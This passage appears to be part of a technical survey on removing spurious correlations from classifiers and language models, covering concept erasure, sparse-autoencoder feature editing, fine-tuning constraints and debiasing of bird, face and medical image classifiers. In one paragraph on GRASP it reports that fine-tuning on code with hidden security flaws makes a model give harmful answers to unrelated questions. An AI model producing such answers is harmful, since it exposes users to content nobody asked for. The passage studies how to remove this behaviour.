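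The last row of the table shows that most of the gap came back when Belrose and colleagues refitted the occupation classifier on the erased representations. LEACE makes the averages for women and men equal over all biographies together, but the gap compares women and men within one occupation, where the averages can still differ. The refitted classifier probably used these remaining differences to recover gender. INLP's occupation-by-occupation training addresses this problem.

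LEACE needs a gender label for each biography from which it computes the averages. It may need fewer labels than INLP used, because only δ depends on gender and the covariance matrix can be estimated from unlabelled biographies. The number of labels mattered little here because pronouns supplied them, but it would matter a great deal for a cue that people have to label by hand. Patil and colleagues saw the need for prior knowledge as a drawback of augmentation, but with these biographies both remedies require someone to identify the bias first, and erasure also requires labels.

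The same projections work on images, as "Correcting medical image classifiers with few examples" describes. "Biases that change between tasks and over time" covers cases where a direction changes after it has been erased.

### When the cue and the label go together

Erasure can remove useful information if gender and occupation are correlated in the data used for fitting. With the hundred photographs, projecting out the difference between the grass and sand averages left a typical cow and a typical camel only about 0.37 apart. LEACE does little better. It turns each (shape, background) pair into (shape − 0.4 × background, 0), which moves a cow on grass to 0.2, a camel on sand to −0.2, a cow on sand to 1.8 and a camel on grass to −1.8. A classifier can still separate cows from camels in this noise-free example, but with real photographs, a little noise would be enough to make it confuse typical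 cows with typical camels.

Ravfogel and colleagues measured this effect on tweets, where the task was to predict sentiment and the cue was the writer's dialect. When each dialect was equally common among happy and sad tweets, INLP lowered accuracy only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Some of that drop probably came simply from losing the cue, since the original classifier was more accurate when the correlation was stronger.

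*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes SPLINCE, a newer method that makes the average representations of men and women equal while preserving the covariance between the representation and the task label. Even SPLINCE can't work if gender and occupation are perfectly correlated. If every professor in the data is a man and every nurse is a woman, making the averages for men and women equal also makes the averages for professors and nurses equal. By Belrose and colleagues' theorem, a linear classifier can then learn nothing about gender or occupation.

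### Information that linear methods miss

A nonlinear classifier can still recover gender when the averages for men and women are equal. Suppose half the women have the value 1 and half −1, while all the men have the value 0. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing, but a rule that checks the distance from zero is always right. On Ravfogel and colleagues' word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3% after INLP, while a small neural network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. The remaining information does no harm if only a linear classifier trained in the usual way follows the erasure, but it matters if further nonlinear layers follow.

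Several research groups have therefore tried to erase nonlinear information too. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) found that even the best earlier method of this kind let a nonlinear classifier predict gender from the biographies better than chance, by 8 percentage points using BERT's representations before fine-tuning and by 14 points after BERT had been fine-tuned to predict occupation.

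Obliviator trains a series of small encoders. Each is trained to reduce the statistical dependence, including nonlinear dependence, between the representation and gender while keeping the information about occupation. None of the nonlinear classifiers its developers tried could then predict gender better than chance. This does not guarantee that every classifier would fail. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that such a guarantee is unattainable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, because a representation could in principle hide gender as a cipher hides a message.

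Stronger erasure generally lowers accuracy more. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports results for LEOPARD, a method that can keep more or fewer dimensions of the representation. With 200 dimensions, a classifier recovered gender 56.8% of the time and occupation 68.5%. With 50 dimensions, the figures were 54.0% and 54.2%. Going from 200 to 50 dimensions thus lowered gender recovery by 2.8 points and occupation accuracy by 14.3 points.

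However, how much occupation accuracy is lost depends on the model. Akbari and colleagues found that complete erasure reduced accuracy only mildly when they used representations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model and gave Obliviator the occupation labels. They infer that the trade-off reflects how a particular model entangles gender with occupation, and not necessarily a real-world link between the two. In an experiment on the same kind of tweets that Ravfogel and colleagues used, skewed data made the trade-off worse for Obliviator as well.

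All of this work requires labels. The method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses occupation labels only for evaluation, but it still needs a gender label for each biography.

### Reading features instead of labelling examples

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where linear erasure fails. Its training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted occupation perfectly and no example could show whether the classifier should predict gender or occupation. The paper's method, SHIFT, relies on a person to make that decision.

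It relies on sparse autoencoders. Single coordinates of a representation rarely have a clear meaning, so a sparse autoencoder rewrites the representation *x* as a sum of many possible features, few of which are active at once:

*x* = *f*₁(*x*)*v*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*v*₂ + … + *b* + error.

Each *v* is a fixed direction, *b* is a constant vector, and each *f* measures how strongly a feature is active. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as the representation has dimensions. A penalty on total activity keeps most features at zero for any given text, and many of the active ones respond to something a person can recognise, such as female names. Switching off a feature means setting its *f* to zero. Unlike projection, this doesn't change the representations of texts where the feature was already inactive.

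Marks and colleagues trained a linear occupation classifier on representations from Pythia-70M, a small language model. They then used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the classifier's answers, and 67 features passed their threshold. For each feature, they read the passages from a general text collection that activated it most, and checked which words the model became more or less likely to produce without it. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to occupation and switched them off.

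The table gives results on a balanced test set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Occupation | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
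| SHIFT, then last-layer retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Retraining on the same male professors and female nurses did not bring the bias back, presumably because little of the gender signal was left for the classifier to use. In one comparison, Marks and colleagues used gender labels to pick the 55 features with the largest effect on gender predictions, and picking features by human judgement worked at least as well.

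The concept bottleneck describes each biography only by its similarity to 20 words such as "hospital" and "tenure", so it relies on knowledge of the core features. SHIFT relies on similar knowledge, since its readers must know what is relevant to being a nurse or a professor. Marks and colleagues write that the method works without knowing the unwanted signals in advance. But they had built the gender bias into the data themselves, so they knew what to expect when they read the features. A stricter test would use readers who did not know about the bias. Gender is also easy to spot in a list of passages, whereas a reader would probably miss Stojnić and colleagues' compression traces.

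Reading 67 features is far less work than labelling 255,710 biographies by hand would be. Most of the work goes into training the autoencoders. Marks and colleagues trained 19 of them for this small model, each on about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), though other users of the model can reuse them. The autoencoders also failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variation in the representations, and any cue in that remainder would stay unreadable. Marks and colleagues gave up trying to apply SHIFT to neurons instead, because almost none of the neurons that mattered to the classifier had a recognisable meaning.

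In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) search for relevant features with a method called CircuitLasso. It records the feature activations once and fits a regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, which avoids computing gradients through the language model. They report accuracy comparable to SHIFT's with substantially less computation.

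### A benchmark built on SHIFT

Other researchers turned SHIFT into a test of autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model instead of a human to select which features to switch off. This filter made little difference to the ranking of autoencoders, as scores with and without it had a correlation of 0.81.

The current version of the benchmark uses a program instead of a reader. As *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes it, the program trains a classifier to predict the spurious label, such as gender, and switches off the features that contribute most to its predictions. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that this recovers, from 0 for none to 1 for all. Marks and colleagues' classifier would score 0.86, since its accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5% and balanced training gave 93.0%. But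 the benchmark requires the gender labels that SHIFT had made unnecessary, so it does not test whether a reader could find the bias.

The score also seems to be a poor measure of autoencoder quality. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four autoencoders on a 2-billion-parameter model and scored them repeatedly during training. With 500 features switched off, the score fell as training went on, which would imply that training made the autoencoders worse. With ten switched off, it fell for two of the four. On artificial data where the true features were known, better autoencoders got lower scores when the program switched off many features. The 2024 evaluation found that scores rose on average during training, with most of the rise in the first 20 million tokens. Chanin's main runs lasted 1.5 billion tokens, which may explain part of the disagreement.

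Chanin concludes that nobody should use the score to evaluate autoencoders. On a widely used autoencoder, the score averaged only 0.17 with ten features switched off and 0.35 with 500. These low figures are little evidence about SHIFT, which reached 0.86, because Marks and colleagues edited many places in the model and chose features by hand. But small differences between autoencoders are hard to interpret. Chanin estimates that a difference between two single runs must exceed 0.03 with ten features, or 0.09 with 500, to be meaningful. *Aligned Training* (2026), for example, reports that a new training method consistently improved the score on one model but had mixed effects on another.

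### Blocking a direction during training

SHIFT edits a classifier after it has learned the bias, whereas concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, intervenes during a language model's training and leaves the training data unchanged. As Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, someone identifies the direction of an unwanted concept, and the training program projects that direction out of the model's internal representations at every step. Relying on the concept then cannot lower the training loss, so training does not encourage it.

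Gilligan-Lee and colleagues raise two objections to projection. First, someone has to label the concept beforehand, but many unwanted effects of fine-tuning are unexpected. For example, training on code with hidden security flaws can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Second, projection removes the concept entirely, even though it may have been useful to the model before fine-tuning.

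Their alternative, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and finds the single strongest pattern in the resulting change to each weight matrix. This pattern is a pair of directions, *u* for what the matrix writes and *v* for what it reads. They then discard the fine-tuned weights and start again, this time subtracting from every update *g* its component along the pattern:

*g* − ⟨*g*, *uv*ᵀ⟩*uv*ᵀ.

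The model keeps what it had already learned about the concept but cannot learn to rely on it more. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the insecure code, GRASP removed all the harmful answers to general questions and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task.

GRASP needs no labels, but it assumes that the unwanted factor leaves a stronger and more consistent trace in the weights than the task does. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that this holds when the pretrained model has not already learned the correlation. They did not test GRASP on biographies. The assumption would probably fail there because a model pretrained on ordinary text has already learned that nurses are mostly women.

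## Generated images and retrained classifiers for birds and faces

A program could use pronouns to identify which biographies were about women. Photographs rarely come with a similar record of the spurious cue, so someone has to look at every picture to label it. Much of the research on image classifiers is about avoiding that work. Researchers usually test their methods on Waterbirds and CelebA.

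Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting water birds and land birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of oceans and lakes, or of bamboo and broadleaf forests. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the cue is gender. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, count the pictures in each group as follows.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
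|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Land bird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Water bird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Water bird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. In CelebA, people without blond hair divide almost evenly into women and men, but only 6% of blond people are men. Blond men are therefore the group at risk of being misclassified. The test set has only 180 of them, so each error lowers the group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

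### Refitting the last layer

With ordinary training, Luo and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 73.2% on Waterbirds and 44.6% on CelebA. The best-known remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), retrains only the network's last layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* introduced DFR, based on the observation that a network can compute the core feature even when its answers depend on the spurious cue.

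A network can't use the background to label the 240 training birds that don't match it, so if it labels them correctly, it has either memorised them or learned something about birds. Most of these experiments also start from ResNet-50, a standard image network, already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes many kinds of bird. The last layer then receives information about both bird and background, and gives the background too much weight.

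DFR has five steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, and compute the representation of each validation picture.
3. Use group labels to draw equally many pictures from every group. The smallest group sets the limit, so this gives 4 × 133 = 532 pictures for Waterbirds and 4 × 182 = 728 for CelebA.
4. Fit a new linear classifier to them from scratch, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero.
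5. Repeat with other random draws, so that the result does not depend on which pictures happened to be in one of them.

DFR reached 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. It needs no group labels for the training pictures, but somebody has to name the bias and label the balanced set. To find 182 blond men in CelebA's validation data, a person would have to go through about 3,000 blond faces, plus a few hundred others for the remaining groups. At five seconds a face, that is roughly five hours' work. ("Correcting medical image classifiers with few examples" looks at how small the balanced set can be.)

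### Group labels used to choose settings

Some methods appear to need no group labels. JTT, short for "just train twice", trains an ordinary model for a few passes, then trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. LfF, described in the section on coloured digits, weights examples by comparing two networks. On CelebA, JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% and LfF reached 77.2%.

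Researchers got these scores by choosing settings on validation data with group labels. Without those labels, JTT scored 40.6% and LfF 24.4%, both worse than ordinary training. The "price of unawareness", a term from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, is about 2.0 for JTT and 3.2 for LfF.

Published comparisons can obscure whether a method uses group labels. Li and colleagues list JTT's 81.1% among the results that use no group labels, whereas Luo and colleagues correctly list it with the methods that rely on labelled validation data. The mistake makes Li and colleagues' own method, NSF, look worse than it should.

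The Waterbirds validation set gives further help because half of each kind of bird appears on each background. A model that relies only on the background therefore scores 50% there, and average accuracy is enough to expose it. CelebA's validation set keeps the imbalance of the training data. Blond men make up 0.9% of it, so a model that got every one of them wrong would lose less than a percentage point of average accuracy. A good result without group labels is therefore more impressive on CelebA than on Waterbirds.

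### Generating the missing pictures

JTT and LfF can only give more weight to exceptions already in the training data. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, tested this limit on images in which each digit usually had its own colour. Accuracy was 67.2% when exceptions made up 1% of the images but half of every training batch. It was 78.0% when the pool of exceptions was about five times as large, even though they filled only 1% of each batch. Having more varied exceptions helped more than repeating a few, which is a reason to generate new ones.

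Several groups have done this with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text descriptions, but it has biases of its own. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, found that it often generated images with water when the prompt described a water bird on land.

Their method, Clustered DreamBooth, needs a group label for every training picture. DreamBooth fine-tunes the generator on a few pictures and teaches it a new word for what they have in common. It works best with three to five pictures of a single thing, such as one dog, but a group like "blond men" contains hundreds of different people. Basu and colleagues therefore divide each group into clusters of similar pictures and fine-tune one generator per cluster, 12 for Waterbirds and 80 for CelebA. They generate 5,000 pictures per group and keep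 the best three quarters, as scored by CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture fits a text or another picture. They train a classifier on these pictures alone, then refit its last layer on the real training data.

Clustered DreamBooth scored 88.1% on Waterbirds and 84.1% on CelebA. Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method of repeatedly shifting weight to the group with the highest loss, uses the same labels and did better, with 91.4% and 88.9%. The order reversed when Basu and colleagues made the bias so severe that 99.9% of the training pictures were typical. Group DRO fell to 23.5% and 27.2%, while Clustered DreamBooth scored 84.2% and 81.8%. Because there were hardly any blond men to train on, they prompted the generators trained on blond women to produce men. The same approach failed on a third dataset, where the task was to classify gender and the cue was age. Many of the generated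 faces were irrelevant, and the unadapted generator did better.

Diffusion-driven balancing (DDB) needs fewer labels. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, keep the background and repaint the bird. They start with the training pictures on which an ordinary model has the lowest loss. Most of these show birds on their usual background. Of the 1,300 land birds they selected, 1,292 were on land. A segmentation program outlines whatever matches the word "bird", and Stable Diffusion repaints that area as a water bird. They teach Stable Diffusion a new word for this dataset's water birds, using 20 to 40 pictures. They prefer pictures of exceptions, here water birds on land, which they find with validation group labels or by looking for high losses.

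They then discard a repainted picture if the ordinary model still scores the old label higher, or if the repainted area adds too little to the score for the new one. This removed 924 of 2,412 pictures for Waterbirds. The filter raised worst-group accuracy from 91.3% to 93.0% on Waterbirds and from 81.7% to 85.8% on CelebA. Because the filter relies on the biased model, it may also discard good pictures that the model misclassifies based on their background.

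DDB's users must name the core feature ("bird" or "hair") but not the cue. Knowing the cue would still have helped with CelebA. Low loss does not single out men among people without blond hair, because neither gender is rare in that group. Of the 12,000 such faces selected for repainting, 5,125 were women, and repainting them would have added more blond women. DDB also relied on validation group labels to choose its settings, which affect the results. Teaching the new word with 30 pictures gave the 93.0% on Waterbirds, while 20 gave 89.9% and 40 gave 90.3%.

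In *ASPIRE*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2023) try to discover the cue automatically. Their program captions a sample of correctly classified training pictures, and GPT-4 lists the objects and background mentioned in each caption, leaving out the object to be classified. Editing programs then remove one listed object at a time or replace the background, and the ordinary model classifies the result. If the model no longer recognizes a dog sled once the dogs are removed, dogs are a possible cue. The possible cues found most often for each class are treated as its cues. The researchers then use the edited pictures without these cues to fine-tune Stable Diffusion, which otherwise draws dogs even when asked for a sled without any.

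A person could read ASPIRE's list of suspected cues and object to it, which is an advantage over methods that never name the cue. But the cue has to be something that a caption mentions and an image editor can remove. ASPIRE would miss Stojnić and colleagues' compression traces, and gender is not a background object in a picture of a face. With ordinary training, ASPIRE's images gave 78.7% on Waterbirds and 50.5% on CelebA.

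### SAGE step by step

SAGE, which Luo and colleagues published in September 2026, uses neither group labels nor a program that names objects. It works as follows:

1. CLIP turns each training picture into a vector, and a clustering program groups similar vectors within each class.
2. Each cluster gets a new word. Luo and colleagues fine-tune Stable Diffusion on the training pictures, describing each by its class and its cluster's word.
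3. They merge words that the generator has come to treat as near-synonyms, because clustering often splits one kind of picture into several clusters. Without this step, a common kind of picture in many small clusters would look rare.
4. They generate as many pictures as the training set contains, choosing each merged cluster with a probability inversely proportional to its size. With clusters of 1,000, 100 and 10 pictures, the probabilities are 0.9%, 9.0% and 90.1%.
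5. They train a classifier in the ordinary way on the real and generated pictures together.
6. They generate a second, small set with equally many pictures from every merged cluster, and refit the last layer on it as in DFR.

SAGE relies on pictures with the same cue ending up in the same cluster, so that small clusters tend to contain the exceptions. Luo and colleagues checked this afterwards with the group labels. On Waterbirds, 93.7% of the pictures had the most common background in their cluster, and on CelebA 98.2% had the most common gender. The Waterbirds figure is weaker evidence, because the group sizes alone would give 86% with one cluster per class. For CelebA that baseline is 58%, so the clusters there do separate men from women. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some small clusters will still reflect an unusual pose or lighting instead of the cue.

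| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 73.2% | 44.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and settings | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| DFR | Balanced set for refitting | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Clustered DreamBooth | Training | 88.1% | 84.1% |
| DDB | Settings and some examples | 93.0% | 85.8% |
| ASPIRE, then DFR | Balanced set for refitting | 85.3% | 85.5% |
| ASPIRE | None | 78.7% | 50.5% |
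| SAGE | None | 89.5% | 85.7% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the scores come from different papers. Even for ordinary training, the papers in this section report scores from 63.7% to 74.6% on Waterbirds and from 42.2% to 62.6% on CelebA. But SAGE clearly beats the label-free version of ASPIRE and comes close to methods that use labels.

### Where SAGE's gain comes from

Luo and colleagues also tested the parts of SAGE separately.

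| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Real pictures | 73.2% | 44.6% |
| Real pictures and others from the unadapted generator | 70.5% | 44.1% |
| Real pictures and SAGE's | 77.5% | 49.8% |
| Real pictures, last layer refitted on the generated balanced set | 88.6% | 82.6% |
| All of SAGE | 89.5% | 85.7% |

Adding generated images to the training data, which is data augmentation in the usual sense, helped little. Most of the gain came with last-layer retraining on the generated balanced set. ASPIRE shows the same pattern, as its CelebA score rose from 50.5% to 85.5% with DFR. SAGE is therefore better described as a way to do last-layer retraining when no labelled balanced set is available.

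The extra training pictures may help so little because of how they are combined with the real ones. Basu and colleagues also found that mixing real and generated pictures in a single round of training worked worse than using them one after the other, and they suspect that the two kinds of picture differ too much. DDB mixes them and still reaches 93.0% on Waterbirds without a separate refitting step, but its training loss gives the average error on generated pictures six times the weight of the average error on real ones for one class, and ten times for the other. Generated pictures can apparently make refitting unnecessary if they are weighted heavily enough, though DDB's designers used group labels to choose the weights.

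On CelebA, Luo and colleagues compared SAGE's generated set with a weak version of DFR. They refitted on 728 real pictures with group labels, but drew the pictures only once and left out the penalty on the weights. This gave 62.8%, so the generated set seemed to beat the real one, but the full DFR procedure gives 88.3%.

SAGE's score on Waterbirds also varies with the number of pictures generated per merged cluster for the balanced set. It was 84.1% with 8 pictures, 88.6% with 12 and 85.9% with 16. The threshold for merging words differs between datasets. Luo and colleagues do not explain how to choose these settings without group labels, so the scores may be somewhat optimistic for a new dataset.

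### Swapping features inside the representation

Lee and colleagues create examples that break the spurious correlation by recombining parts of the representation, without generating images. Their method is therefore both data augmentation and a change to the representation.

Two encoders each turn a picture into a vector, one meant for the core feature and the other for the cue. Each encoder has its own classifier, which takes both vectors as input, but each classifier's training error adjusts only its own encoder. The two encoders learn their parts in the same way as LfF's two networks. After 10,000 training steps, the program starts shuffling the cue vectors among the pictures in each batch. In the cow and camel notation, a cow on grass is (1, 2) and a camel on sand is (−1, −2). Swapping the second numbers gives (1, −2), which represents a cow on sand without requiring an image of one.

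The core classifier still has to name the animal that the core vector came from, so the cue vector no longer helps it. The variety comes from the plentiful typical pictures. Delaying the swap matters because the two vectors are not yet well separated early in training. On coloured digits with 1% exceptions, accuracy was 74.0% without swapping, 72.3% with swapping from the start and 81.7% with delayed swapping. Ordinary training scored 52.1% and LfF 61.9%.

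The gain on faces was much smaller. Lee and colleagues built a dataset in which nearly all the women were young and nearly all the men were old, and the task was to tell young from old. On young men and old women, ordinary training scored 56.9%, LfF 62.2% and the swapping method 63.9%. Random guessing would score 50%. Separating age from gender in a face is presumably harder than separating shape from colour in a digit.

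Knowing the bias would have helped with the digits. ReBias, a method built around a network that processes only small patches and therefore relies on colour and texture, scored 87.4% on the digits but 59.5% on the faces, where that knowledge is of little use.

Morerio, Ragonesi and Murino (2024), in *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation*, use a related method that blends whole examples. They stop ordinary training early, treat the examples the model gets right as typical and the rest as exceptions, and then train on weighted averages of examples from the two groups. This split is a rough guess, and its correlation with the true split was about 0.6 on images where texture was the spurious cue.

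### Working on the vectors directly

Generating images may be unnecessary if the representation already contains the core feature, as DFR's results suggest. NSF, a method from Li and colleagues, flags examples that lie closer to the other class's average. Without group labels, it reached 91.1% on Waterbirds, higher than SAGE, and 84.3% on CelebA, slightly lower than SAGE. Luo and colleagues do not include NSF in their comparison.

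Much of NSF's gain also comes from refitting the last layer. In one Waterbirds experiment, refitting on a balanced set of flagged and unflagged pictures raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.9% without changing the representation, and adding the learned transformation raised it to 91.4%. But Li and colleagues learn the transformation from validation pictures, and in the Waterbirds validation set the background is already unrelated to the bird. A user whose data are all biased would not have such pictures. The CelebA result is more reliable evidence because its validation set is as imbalanced as its training set.

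Li and colleagues also swapped the roles on CelebA, so that gender became the label and hair colour the cue. This kind of change ruined EIIL's results on the coloured digits, but NSF still raised worst-group accuracy slightly, from 90.6% to 92.4%.

With group labels for every training picture, more is possible. Park and colleagues call their penalty on alignment with the background direction SCER. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the worst group's error rate is

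Φ(½*S* − ½*C*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *S* is large if the backgrounds are far apart in the representation and the classifier's weights point along that difference. *C* measures the same for the difference between classes on a given background. If *S* and *C* are equal, the classifier gets half of the worst group wrong, and if *C* exceeds *S* by 2, it gets 16% wrong. SCER adds a penalty on *S* and a reward for *C* to the loss of the worst group.

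In Park and colleagues' comparison, SCER scored 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, while Group DRO scored 78.6% and 89.0%. Other papers report about 90% for Group DRO on Waterbirds, so SCER's large lead there is probably due in large part to a weak baseline. Its advantage may be clearer when a group is missing from training. On coloured digits with one of the four groups left out, SCER reached 59.6% on the worst group and Group DRO reached 44.1%. Park and colleagues also ran SCER on groups that EIIL inferred, but only for coloured digits, where colour is known to be easy to detect.

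### What the methods cost to run

The methods that work on the representations need far less computation. Once the network has computed the representations, NSF takes about two seconds for Waterbirds and three for CelebA on one consumer graphics card. DFR only fits linear classifiers.

For DDB, outlining, repainting and scoring the pictures took one hour for Waterbirds and five for CelebA on an A100, a data-centre processor. The computation Clustered DreamBooth needs grows with the number of groups times the number of clusters. Luo and colleagues fine-tune SAGE's generator on two consumer graphics cards and do not report the time. Their settings imply about two million training steps for CelebA (100 passes through 162,770 pictures, eight at a time). SAGE must then generate 162,770 new pictures.

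For these two datasets, the extra computing brings little improvement. Someone who can identify the bias could label a balanced set for CelebA in an afternoon and expect a better result from DFR than from SAGE. Generating images is easier to justify when exceptions are almost absent, as in Basu and colleagues' experiment with 99.9% typical pictures. Results may also improve with better generators, since Clustered DreamBooth, DDB and SAGE all use versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022.

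### Weaker and rarer biases

Waterbirds has a severe bias because its designers put it there. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, ask whether biases that nobody planted look the same. They measure two things. The magnitude of a cue is the KL divergence between the overall frequencies of the labels and their frequencies among examples with that cue. For the hundred photographs of cows and camels, half of all the animals are cows but 90% of those on grass are, so the magnitude of grass is

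0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

The prevalence of bias is the share of examples that carry any cue above a chosen magnitude. All 100 photographs show grass or sand, so prevalence is 100%. If we added 900 photographs taken in barns, with as many cows as camels, the magnitude of grass would stay at 0.51 but prevalence would fall to 10%.

Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 100% in the usual benchmarks, with a threshold of 0.1. They found 8% in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs where men appear with skateboards more often than women do, and 15% in COMPAS, a set of risk scores for criminal defendants with a well-known racial bias. Applying the same definitions to the group sizes above gives 100% for Waterbirds and 42% for CelebA, because in CelebA knowing that someone is a man helps a good deal in predicting hair colour, while knowing that someone is a woman helps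 very little. CelebA is therefore more realistic than Waterbirds, but still more biased than COCO or COMPAS.

Kuang and colleagues then varied the bias in coloured digits and measured accuracy on balanced test data. The last column shows LfF with their modification.

| Bias in the training digits | Ordinary training | LfF | Lee and colleagues | LfF, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 75.2% | 93.2% |
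| Weak and rare | 91.7% | 69.7% | 74.9% | 91.1% |
| Strong but rare | 89.8% | 63.3% | 72.2% | 89.1% |
| Strong and everywhere | 53.4% | 64.6% | 67.4% | 68.0% |

LfF and the swapping method helped only in the last row, which resembles the usual benchmarks, and did much worse than ordinary training in the other rows. Most of the digits in those rows carry no cue, so the network meant to learn only the bias learns their shapes instead. Because it then classifies these digits easily, they get little weight in training the second network, even though they are the best examples for learning shape.

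Shuffling patches of each picture, as Puli and colleagues do, prevents the biased network from learning shape. This modification removed nearly all of the harm and raised JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 73.1% to 81.6%.

Kuang and colleagues did not test DFR, NSF or generated pictures in this way. NSF relies on a strong bias, which Li and colleagues name as a limitation. DFR should be safer because it does not have to guess which examples are exceptions, but it can lower average accuracy. On CelebA, where the test data are as lopsided as the training data, average accuracy was 95.5% with ordinary training, 91.3% with DFR and 90.1% with SAGE. Such a loss is reasonable when accuracy for blond men rises by more than 40 points, but not when the bias is too weak to do them much harm.

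## Correcting medical image classifiers with few examples

CelebA's validation data contain 182 blond men, which is enough for DFR to refit the last layer on a balanced set. Medical datasets are often much smaller, and a hospital may have only a handful of images that break the usual link between a disease and an irrelevant feature such as the scanner used. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison of five correction methods under these conditions.

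### Eight training images in each rare group

Two of Delzer and Bender's five image collections are medical. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue, and the task is to tell whether the tissue contains breast cancer metastases. They used images from two hospitals whose slides differ in colour, one pinker and the other more purple. Follicles contains 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, each an immature egg cell with its surrounding cells. The task is to distinguish "primordial" follicles, which have a single ring of granulosa cells, from "growing" ones, which have more. Growing follicles are usually larger, so size is a spurious cue, and classifying by size alone would get 82% of the images right.

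The other three datasets have cues that are easier to study. In Squares, an artificial dataset, the core feature is the brightness of a small square and the cue is the brightness of the background. In CelebA Smiling, a watermark is more opaque on most of the smiling faces. CelebA Blond uses hair colour and gender, as in the previous section.

Delzer and Bender made two 1,000-image versions of every collection except Follicles. In the symmetric version, the cue matches the label in 98% of each class, which gives groups of 490, 10, 10 and 490 images. In the asymmetric version, one class divides into groups of 250 and 250, and the other into groups of 490 and 10. Each group of 10 has 8 training images and 2 validation images. Follicles kept its natural imbalance, with 93 training images in the smallest group.

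They trained one network on each version in the ordinary way, from random weights, and gave every correction method the same biased network. On the symmetric hospital data, this network scored 99.0% on validation images but 55.3% on test images with equal groups, so the validation score alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Two ways to use a labelled direction

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC change how the network represents or uses the cue, and both need someone to label which images contain it. They use these labels to estimate the cue's direction in the representation, preferably by comparing averages within one class, such as the averages for cows on grass and cows on sand.

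P-ClArC projects that direction out by setting every image's value along it to the average for images without the cue. If sand counts as "without the cue", a cow on grass at (1, 2) and a cow on sand at (1, −2) both become (1, −2). The old classifier would now call every animal a camel, so Delzer and Bender retrained the layers that follow the projection.

RR-ClArC, short for "Right Reason ClArC", leaves the representation alone and adds a penalty to the training loss:

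classification error + λ(∇*f*(*a*) · *v*)²

Here *a* is the representation, *f* is the score that the rest of the network computes from it, and *v* is the cue's direction. The gradient ∇*f* measures how much the score changes when the representation moves slightly in each direction. For the cow classifier with weights of 1 on shape and 1.6 on background, the gradient is (1, 1.6) and *v* is (0, 1), so the penalty is λ × 1.6² = 2.56λ. Training can lower the penalty by reducing the weight on background. The layers that compute *a* stay frozen, because otherwise training could move the cue to a different direction that the penalty doesn't cover.

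### Asking an expert whether the class has changed

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) changes the data instead. It needs no cue labels, and it works as follows in Delzer and Bender's version:

1. Train an image generator on the biased training images.
2. For each training and validation image, generate four small edits that flip the network's answer, each by changing a different feature.
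3. Show each original and its edit to an expert, who decides whether the class has really changed.
4. If it has not, add the edited image to the data with its original label. If it has, discard the edit.
5. Refit the network's last layer on the enlarged dataset.

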